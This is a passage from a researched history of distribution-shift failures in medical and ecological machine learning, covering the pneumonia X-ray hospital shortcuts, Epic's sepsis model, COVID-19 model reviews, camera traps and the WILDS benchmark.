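At any new hospital, every film gets the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5 within hospital A and within hospital B.

Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 when they ranked their real test films by hospital alone. This was higher than in the example because nearly three quarters of the films came from the NIH, where pneumonia was rare, so the NIH supplied an even larger share of the healthy patients. Prevalence does not affect an AUC measured within one hospital, but if a model can distinguish the hospitals, its AUC on pooled films can depend heavily on how much prevalence differs between them.

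A network trained to identify which hospital system a film came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the source without it. Zech and colleagues divided each film in a sample of 100 NIH films into 49 regions and found that an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images might be responsible.

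Training a model for only one hospital may not avoid the problem. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into emergency department and inpatient images without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use differences between the machines' images to help predict the diagnosis.

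None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut, because an image can contain information that doesn't affect a model's answer. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. A network trained on the group with a 5% rate at both hospitals had an AUC of 0.739 on pooled films and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled films but was 0.641 in Indiana. The higher pooled score is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

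Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold for each test so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled films, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia. It cleared 45% at Mount Sinai alone, and only 23% at the NIH and in Indiana. The pooled result would have led a buyer to expect better performance than any of the three hospitals would get.

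Even so, the network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three when tested in Indiana. Pooling the data may have slightly improved the model while also producing a very misleading test score, though 39 cases are too few to be sure.

The shortcut was probably not the only cause. Software labelled the Mount Sinai films from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. Most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Zech and colleagues could not fully separate these influences.

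The study was entirely retrospective, and its authors called the task "simulated". They worried that clinicians might overestimate a system's accuracy and harm patients as a result. They did not find that every model fails at every new hospital, but the result was soon stated more broadly. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), which tries to train a network to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, opens by stating that models perform significantly worse in different hospital systems.

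### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A shortcut can also go unnoticed within a single dataset. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH films to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

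The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network was therefore worst at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill but is usually benign once treated. Its AUC would probably be closer to 0.77 in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a drain.

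Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case, and a good average can hide poor results on one of them. A model for hip fractures had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures, but only 90% of subtle ones. A third model, for detecting any abnormality in limb X-rays, had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The lower score was partly due to poor labels, as only 60% of the diseased joints had originally been marked abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that the weakness on joint disease would matter to patients, because such disease is rarely urgent or surprising.

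They tried three ways of finding hidden groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance, but may leave one out. An expert can study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. For collapsed lungs, simple clustering produced a high-error group, in which 17% of patients had drains, and a low-error group, in which 84% did. Clustering found nothing useful on the limb X-rays.

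These were all retrospective tests on images from the same source as the training images, so the data had not shifted. The shift would come with use, when the model was applied to patients at an earlier stage of treatment. External validation might not have revealed the problem, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a model relying on common medical practice might work at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use, a weakness the asthma rule shared.

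Oakden-Rayner and colleagues imagined a regulator approving such a model because of its average score, and wanted developers to measure and report results for important subgroups. Tang, Seah and colleagues, most of them from the company Annalise.ai, checked a chest X-ray model for this problem in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (2023). Researchers are still studying the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for hidden groups when hospitals have not recorded the information that would define them, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing patients by recorded attributes cannot reveal errors caused by unrecorded features of the image.

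### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

The Thai case was a trial, in working clinics, of a Google model for detecting retinal disease caused by diabetes. The disease can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. The model could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

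Google and Thai doctors had already tested the model on stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports an analysis of 25,326 images, all clear enough to grade, so the test did not show what would happen to patients whose images were too unclear to grade.

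Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the system's use at 11 clinics by watching screenings and interviewing nurses, while a separate study measured its accuracy. Developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The study's rules then required those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image, and at one clinic with a slow connection the staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

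Distribution shift was part of the cause, since the clinics' photographs were worse than those the model was trained on. But the model handled unfamiliar inputs roughly as Liang and "Concrete Problems" had recommended. It gave no diagnosis for a fifth of the images and referred those patients to a person. This was safer than giving a wrong diagnosis, but the person was a long journey away, and a patient could lose a day's work making the trip.

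Part of the solution required no change to the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' records before anyone had to travel. Beede also describes benefits, such as letting nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

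Other writers have made the episode sound much worse. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) says the system could not handle the low-quality images and blames the developers' poor understanding of how the clinics worked, which is a fair criticism. *A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* says the tool reduced the quality of care. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* says the system performed poorly and the study was halted mainly because of persistent problems with image quality.

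The trial's results are hard to reconcile with those last two accounts. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the trial screened 7,940 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and analyzed 7,651 of them. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Beede and colleagues had documented delays, frustration and unnecessary referrals, which are real harms to patients, but they had not shown that the model was bad at diagnosis.

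### Camera traps at new locations

Wildlife cameras offer a cleaner experiment than medicine, where it is hard to change the hospital without also changing the patients, the equipment and the labels. Biologists use camera traps to photograph any animal that sets off a motion or heat sensor. Sorting the pictures by hand is slow enough to limit research. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot.

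In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a classifier on images taken on even-numbered days at ten locations. They tested it on images taken on odd-numbered days at the same locations and on images from nine others, keeping the last location for tuning.

The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of images from familiar locations and 41% from new ones. Cropping the pictures to show only the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. The gap fell from 22 percentage points to about 11, so the surroundings probably mattered, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences.

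Beery and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. All the cameras were in one region, so the animals were not new to the classifier. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so label shift is an unlikely cause. Training on more photographs from the same places did not help much. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. They estimated that the classifier needed 20 times as many examples of an animal to do as well at new locations as at familiar ones.

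The ability to find animals in pictures transferred to new locations much better than the ability to name them. A detector that drew boxes around animals scored about 77% on a standard measure at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. When it could use its most confident result from a short burst of pictures, it scored about 85% at both.

This is the nearest of the five cases to pure covariate shift, because the correct label for a coyote is the same in every location. It was also a retrospective test, although it used the same unfiltered stream of pictures that biologists have to sort. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) described the practical problem more strongly in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, writing that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region, where both the species and the background may be unfamiliar. They proposed finding the animals with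 a general detector, which transfers well, and then training a classifier on a small number of labelled images from the new region.

In 2018, Beery and colleagues were motivated partly by curiosity about whether image classifiers learn concepts or only match patterns. They also listed practical uses, including self-driving cars in new cities, security cameras in new buildings and rovers on other planets. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation supported the work. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019), which presents a competition based on camera-trap images, adds that progress would directly help biodiversity research. Researchers later included the images in standard benchmarks, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images and photographs from the Serengeti to test models across continents.

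### Clinical safety borrows from AI safety

Caruana, Zech, Oakden-Rayner, Beery and their co-authors did not give long-term AI risk as a reason for their work. The medical researchers wanted to protect patients from models that looked better than they were, and the ecological work could be justified without a danger that serious.

Some medical writers took ideas from AI safety research, which had itself used medical examples. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, applied categories from "Concrete Problems" to patient care. They submitted the article to *BMJ Quality & Safety*, a medical journal, in May 2018, less than two years after "Concrete Problems" appeared. According to Healthcare IT News' *AI in healthcare*, the article sorts the issues into short, medium and long term. All are problems that machine learning may meet in healthcare,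 and the long-term concern is software directly controlling equipment that patients depend on, not a system that threatens humanity. Challen (2019) also wrote about the subject in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, for an American government agency that works on patient safety. "Concrete Problems" had avoided extreme scenarios, so doctors could use its categories without taking a view on superintelligence, which probably made the categories easier to adopt.

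Saria and Subbaswamy's *Tutorial* (2019), a guide to safe and reliable machine learning, drew mostly on the older tradition of reliability engineering. They presented it at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and justified it by the growing use of machine learning in bank loans, imprisonment, medical care and hiring. They argued that machine learning, unlike the engineering of bridges and nuclear plants, lacked a framework for reasoning about failures and their "potentially catastrophic effects". Steinhardt had also compared AI with bridges in 2015, before arguing that highly capable AI would need something more. Saria and Subbaswamy stayed with reliability engineering, which they divided into preventing failures, detecting them and maintaining the system afterwards.

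Saria and Subbaswamy's main proposal for prevention was to anticipate shifts. They recommended drawing a diagram of what causes what in the data, marking the parts that might change, and building a model whose predictions don't depend on those parts. This avoided the need for data from the new setting, which most existing methods required and developers often cannot get in advance. For the pneumonia patients of the 1990s, a developer would mark doctors' treatment decisions as likely to change, so the model could not rely on the good outcomes those decisions had produced for asthmatics.

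This works only if someone thinks of the change beforehand. Zech and colleagues discovered the reversed colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays only after inspecting the images by hand. For unforeseen shifts, Saria and Subbaswamy suggested checking each prediction as the model makes it. A system would reject a prediction if the new case was unlike the training data, or if the model had done badly on similar training cases.

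They used the pneumonia study as an example of shift and said the model did significantly worse at two other hospital networks, although Zech and colleagues had found a significant drop for each single-hospital model at only one of the two. They also cited "Concrete Problems", but only as further reading on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They did not mention the paper's section on distribution shift, which dealt largely with the same kind of predictive model as their tutorial.

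## Failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, 2020–2021

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks, and advocates of distribution-shift research soon had new examples to cite. Three often appear together, although they have little in common. In the first, a hospital switched off a working alert system when COVID-19 patients arrived. In the second, researchers built hundreds of models for COVID-19, and reviewers thought very few of them were sound. In the third, an independent test showed that the hospital's alert system performed badly, but it used records from before the pandemic.

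### Michigan switches off its sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital was using it when the pandemic began. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital's committee on clinical AI turned the alerts off.

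The best-known account of the shutdown is *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the Michigan committee. They called the alerts spurious and gave two reasons. The demographic characteristics of the patients had changed, which is a covariate shift, and the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift. The second reason explains false alarms better, because a fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 could easily be a sign of the new virus in April 2020, and the model could not account for that.

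Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the alerts had increased. They counted at most one alert per patient per day at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the week starting 21 days before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week starting 21 days after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

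Part of that rise has nothing to do with the model. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so many of their healthier patients were missing. Suppose that none of the missing patients would have set off an alert. The share would then have risen to

953 / 6,634 ≈ 14%

even if the model had treated everyone else exactly as before. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from mistakes, and the study cannot separate the two, because Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct. More than a quarter of the people in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may have picked out patients who were in real danger.

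The evidence that the alerts were spurious is the judgement of the staff who dealt with them. That judgement deserves some weight, but Finlayson and colleagues gave no count of false alarms. Even a correct alert could still have been unhelpful. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that extra alerts are disruptive when staff are already stretched. Larger hospitals generally had an increase in alerts, while smaller hospitals varied.

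This is still the best pandemic example of a sudden change disrupting a deployed model. The documented harm was nurses' lost time and attention, and there is no count of patients harmed. The hospital reacted fairly quickly, but it relied on nurses' complaints. A daily tally of patients with alerts would have hinted at the problem earlier, since their share across the 24 hospitals was already 11% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third.

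### New models that recognised the wrong thing

Researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and some reported accuracy as high as 99%. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such models had learned. Developers had mostly published instructions instead of finished models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a network typical of dozens of studies, then varied it to produce hundreds of versions.

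They trained the networks on a dataset built the same way as those in the published papers, then tested them on images held back from that dataset and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The networks did very well on the held-back images. On the second dataset their accuracy fell by half, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked. The school's announcement does not define accuracy, so the size of the drop is unclear. Half of a perfect score on a balanced yes-or-no test is no better than guessing, whereas an AUC halfway between perfect and guessing is 0.75.

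To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the parts of each image that most affected the answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm. Such maps can be hard to interpret, so the team also changed the images. They used a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the original networks. They also swapped the written text between a positive and a negative image, and found that the networks had been relying on it.

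The cause was an extreme version of the problem in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other. In many COVID-19 datasets, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. A rule that detects the source then gives the same answers on the training data as a rule that detects the disease, so the data provide no basis for choosing the right one.

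A common way to weaken such a link is to weight each training image by

P(y)P(s) / P(y, s)

where y is whether the patient has COVID-19 and s is the source of the image. Suppose there are 500 positive images and 500 negative ones, and that source A supplied 450 of the positives and 50 of the negatives, while source B supplied the rest. Each image from the two large groups gets a weight of about 0.56, and each image from the two small groups gets a weight of 5. All four groups then count equally, so knowing the source no longer helps to predict the disease. But if source A supplied all 500 positives and source B all 500 negatives, the two small groups are empty and there is nothing to weight. Joseph Janizek, one of the paper's authors, made the same point about existing corrections in general: they can help when the association is partial, but not when it is perfect.

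Janizek also said that changing a network's architecture made little difference, while changing the data or collecting better data made a large one. The team's main recommendation was that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients. That may not be enough, because networks trained on the team's second dataset, which came from a single region and looked less vulnerable to the problem, also did much worse on outside images.

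Alex DeGrave thought that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. One model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research. The X-ray networks are therefore good evidence of how a model can pass an evaluation without learning to recognize the disease, but they do little to show that deployed AI was harming patients.

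### What the reviews of COVID-19 models counted

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how patients would fare. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. Of these, 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review, or 62 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They judged none of the models in those papers fit for clinical use.

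The reviewers rejected 258 relevant papers, including some from leading journals, for poor documentation. They stressed that this was not a judgment of the models themselves, so their review should not be read as having examined 2,212 models and found them all useless.

The remaining papers had serious flaws. Sixteen used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score very well on that data by telling children from adults, but it would be useless on an adult ward. Another problem was that technicians take chest X-rays in two ways, one of which they use mainly for patients too ill to stand. A model can therefore learn to treat the camera position as a sign of severe disease. Roberts and colleagues also cite a study in which Maguolo and a co-author removed the lungs from the images. A model could still tell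 which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

External validation should catch many of these problems, but 47 of the 61 papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of those the "external" dataset included the images used to train the model. This mistake was easy to make because people were merging public collections and redistributing them under new names. Roberts and colleagues called the results "Frankenstein datasets".

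Many papers had problems other than distribution shift. They used data from too few patients, gave no margin of error or did not explain how the final model was chosen. These problems can make a result untrustworthy even at the hospital that supplied the data.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed a wider range of models, including simple scoring formulas that use age, symptoms and blood tests. They planned their BMJ paper, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as a living review, to be updated as new studies appeared. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66 models. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that its reported performance was probably overstated, and recommended none of them. One common mistake was to leave out patients who had neither recovered nor died when a study ended. This excludes people with long illnesses, so the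 remaining patients are not typical of those a doctor has to assess.

The results had improved slightly by the final version of the BMJ review, accepted in July 2022. It covered 731 models, of which 606 predicted either who would catch COVID-19 or how patients would fare. The reviewers rated 29 of those 606 at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk. "None was usable" is a fair summary of their findings in spring 2020, but not two years later. COVID-PRECISE, the group behind the review, adds on its page *Living review* that every type of model was prone to bias, including those that used advanced AI. That makes it harder to blame the failures on anything specific to machine learning, since haste and unrepresentative patients can also spoil a risk score calculated by hand.

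### Epic's sepsis model was weak before the pandemic

In 2021 a Michigan team also published the first prominent independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues). Using records of 38,455 hospital stays, the team found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%) and set off alerts in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Alerts would have been most useful for patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, and the model found only 183 of those.

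The records run from December 2018 to October 2019. Doctors in Wuhan first recognised the new virus in December 2019, so COVID-19 cannot explain any of these results. Readers can easily confuse them with the shutdown, which involved the same model at the same hospital and became widely known in the same year. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, an article for health managers, combines the two. It describes the missed cases of 2018 and 2019, then credits the same study with finding that the pandemic had caused a shift.

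Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation and was the only Michigan author of the letter about the shutdown, gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He blamed the outcome that Epic had trained its model to predict. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and billing practices vary. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it.

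The model also used antibiotics as an input. A patient who has just received antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but an alert at that point gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan team tried to exclude such late predictions. Kamran and colleagues later went further and used only predictions from before treatment began, which reduced the model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

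As with the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, external validation could miss this problem, at least if the testers used Epic's definitions. One team that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

Epic objected, correctly, that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms. But a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Singh, whose criticism was milder than many retellings of it, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what should count as sepsis and when it starts.

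### Later versions of the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, defined sepsis by the clinical consensus definition Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, and let each hospital adapt the model to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it without showing doctors the scores, at Tufts Medicine, using a version not adapted to local records.

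| Test | Version | Definition of sepsis | AUC per hospital visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | Federal criteria and diagnosis codes | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Same four health systems | 2, adapted locally | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, trained locally | Three definitions | 0.85–0.94 |
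| Tufts, 2024 | 2, not adapted | Sepsis-3 | 0.86 |

Differences between hospitals probably contributed to the first version's poor result at Michigan. Even with a single definition of sepsis, its AUC varied from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. Some of that variation may arise only because certain patients are harder to rank. When Dutta and colleagues looked eight hours ahead, the second version had an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is already very ill.

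But the way analysts measure performance can also produce large differences, even with the same patients. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. At Tufts, it was 0.86 when researchers used one score per hospital stay, and 0.62 when they checked throughout each stay whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The second method showed about 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method takes a septic patient's highest score from the hours just before sepsis began and ignores false alarms on earlier days. Epic's and Michigan's figures differed by 0.13 to 0.20, so these measurement choices could account for much of the gap.

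The second version performed better than the first on the same patients at all four health systems. It is hard to tell why, because Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data together. The Tufts result was similar to the others even though nobody had adapted the model to Tufts's records, which suggests that local training is not the whole explanation. False alarms are still a problem. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital's threshold could be badly wrong for another.

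Hospitals have been slow to act on these findings. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Michigan itself relied on the first version's alerts until it introduced the second in late 2024, according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study. The hospital must therefore have turned the alerts back on after April 2020, which makes the shutdown a pause, although Finlayson and colleagues had written that the committee decided to "decommission" the model.

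### The letter to the New England Journal of Medicine

Finlayson and colleagues told the Michigan story in a few sentences. Most of their letter is practical advice to doctors, who they thought were responsible for spotting AI failures but might not be prepared to do so. They grouped shifts by what had changed in the hospital rather than by the mathematical categories of covariate, label and concept shift.

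**Changes in technology** include new scanners, laboratory tests and record-keeping software. A software update can change the definition of a variable that a model depends on, even if nobody meant to affect the model.

**Changes in population and setting** include mergers that bring in rural patients, new treatments, changing seasons and new diseases. The example for new diseases comes from outside hospitals. Google Flu Trends, which tracked influenza, failed to capture the swine flu epidemic.

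Changes in behaviour can be less obvious. Some surgeons draw on the skin around a mole before removing it, and the ink affects models that classify moles. A celebrity's diagnosis may bring in patients with milder symptoms or none. When insurers pay more for sepsis than for other conditions, hospitals record more sepsis. Doctors may also change how they work because they rely on the model.

According to the letter, doctors should notice when a model's output differs from their judgement, and consider whether their patients or methods are unusual or have recently changed. Its recommendations for hospitals are to make problems easy to report, to tell staff what happened to their reports, and to run a model silently in a new setting before showing anyone its output.

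These precautions are sensible, and none depends on a view about long-term AI risk, which the letter does not mention. Its funders were the Food and Drug Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and a medical research institute. Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy, whose 2019 tutorial had treated shift as a reliability engineering problem, co-wrote the letter.

Other writers also used the letter as a short account of the shutdown from a leading medical journal. Later in 2021, the study of 24 hospitals cited it both for the shutdown and for the idea that distribution shift caused it. DHInsights repeated much of the letter's advice. Finlayson and colleagues had called Michigan an extreme example and warned that many shifts are subtler, but that qualification can easily be lost when the case is the only evidence given for the problem.

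### Whether better training would have prevented the failures

The pandemic cases are a good argument for testing models locally and monitoring them after installation, but a weaker one for inventing training methods that make models less sensitive to shift, which was the research many machine learning researchers wanted to do.

Epic trained its first model before COVID-19 existed. Percy Liang's proposal to train for the worst case in a family of distributions would have helped only if someone had thought to include a new disease that caused fever in huge numbers of people. Saria and Subbaswamy's approach is more promising, since a developer might have guessed that the link between fever and bacterial infection was unstable and stopped the model from relying on it. But the model would then have lacked a useful sign of sepsis in every ordinary year.

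Finlayson and colleagues did not claim that such a method would have kept the Michigan alerts working. Their checklist has 14 questions about possible shifts, and it recommends "shift-stable" learning algorithms for two of them, new clinical settings and changes in clinical practice. For new diseases, it suggests retraining the model or switching it off for a while. This suggests that they did not expect shift-stable algorithms to handle new diseases, since Saria and Subbaswamy had written about such models and had every reason to recommend them where they would work.

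The better remedies in the other cases were also fairly mundane. The X-ray researchers needed infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. Epic needed a better definition of sepsis and a rule against counting predictions that came after treatment. A better algorithm trained on the same data to predict the same billing codes would probably only have predicted those codes more accurately. Buyers needed an independent test of the model sooner than three years after it went on sale.

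A researcher could accept all this and still want better algorithms. Hospitals cannot always collect balanced data, and most associations between a disease and the source of the data are partial, so a training method can learn from the examples that don't fit the association. Su-In Lee, the X-ray study's senior author, expected that researchers would eventually find reliable ways to stop models from learning shortcuts. The pandemic gave researchers a reason to look for such methods, but it did not test the existing ones.

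## Turning the failures into benchmarks and testing the remedies, 2019–2026

Testing such methods required suitable benchmarks, the shared datasets and scoring rules that researchers use to compare their work. Most benchmarks drew training and test data from the same source. Researchers who studied shift often created it artificially, for example by recolouring handwritten digits or by training on photographs and testing on cartoons. These shifts are easy to analyse but unlike the changes a hospital would encounter.

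*WILDS* collects ten datasets from fields where distribution shift was already a practical problem. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues posted the benchmark in December 2020 and published it at ICML in 2021. Their co-authors included Sara Beery, who had led the camera-trap study, and Percy Liang.

### Ten datasets with realistic shifts

Every example in WILDS belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. Each domain *d* has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a mixture of them:

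P_train = Σ q_d P_d

where q_d is the share of examples from domain *d*. The test data mix the domains in different proportions. If the test domains had a share of zero in training, the task is domain generalization, which means doing well on a source the model has never seen. If the training data included every domain but some were rare, Koh and colleagues call the problem subpopulation shift, and they usually score a model on the domain where it does worst.

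They chose datasets by three criteria. The shift had to make standard models substantially worse. The task and the scoring had to reflect a real use, which they worked out with experts in each field. The data also had to offer "leverage", meaning information that a better method could exploit, such as training examples from several labelled hospitals.

The tumour dataset has 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to identify which ones contain a tumour. A model trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals, but 70.3% of those from another hospital. Guessing would score 50%. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the main cause is differences in how hospitals stain their slides.

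The camera-trap dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras and 182 categories of animal. A model's score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 at cameras seen in training to 31.0 at new ones. For the poverty dataset, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images of 23 countries. The correlation between its estimates and survey results was 0.60 when the training data included some examples from the test countries, and 0.45 when it included none. Both figures are for whichever areas, urban or rural, had the lower correlation.

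These gaps are hard to measure because the test data may also be harder than the training data. In another of the datasets, models must find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, any model will do worse there, including one trained on them. Koh and colleagues therefore compared a model trained on the European images with one trained on a mixture that included North American images, testing both on North American fields. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so the difference must come from their training data.

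The poverty comparison has the same safeguard, but the tumour and camera-trap comparisons do not. Its absence matters little for the cameras, because Koh and colleagues split hundreds of them at random, but the tumour test images all come from one hospital. If that hospital's slides happen to be difficult, the drop of 23 percentage points overstates the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues warn that performance can vary substantially between domains, and that developers might tailor methods to that one hospital.

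### The shifts that WILDS left out

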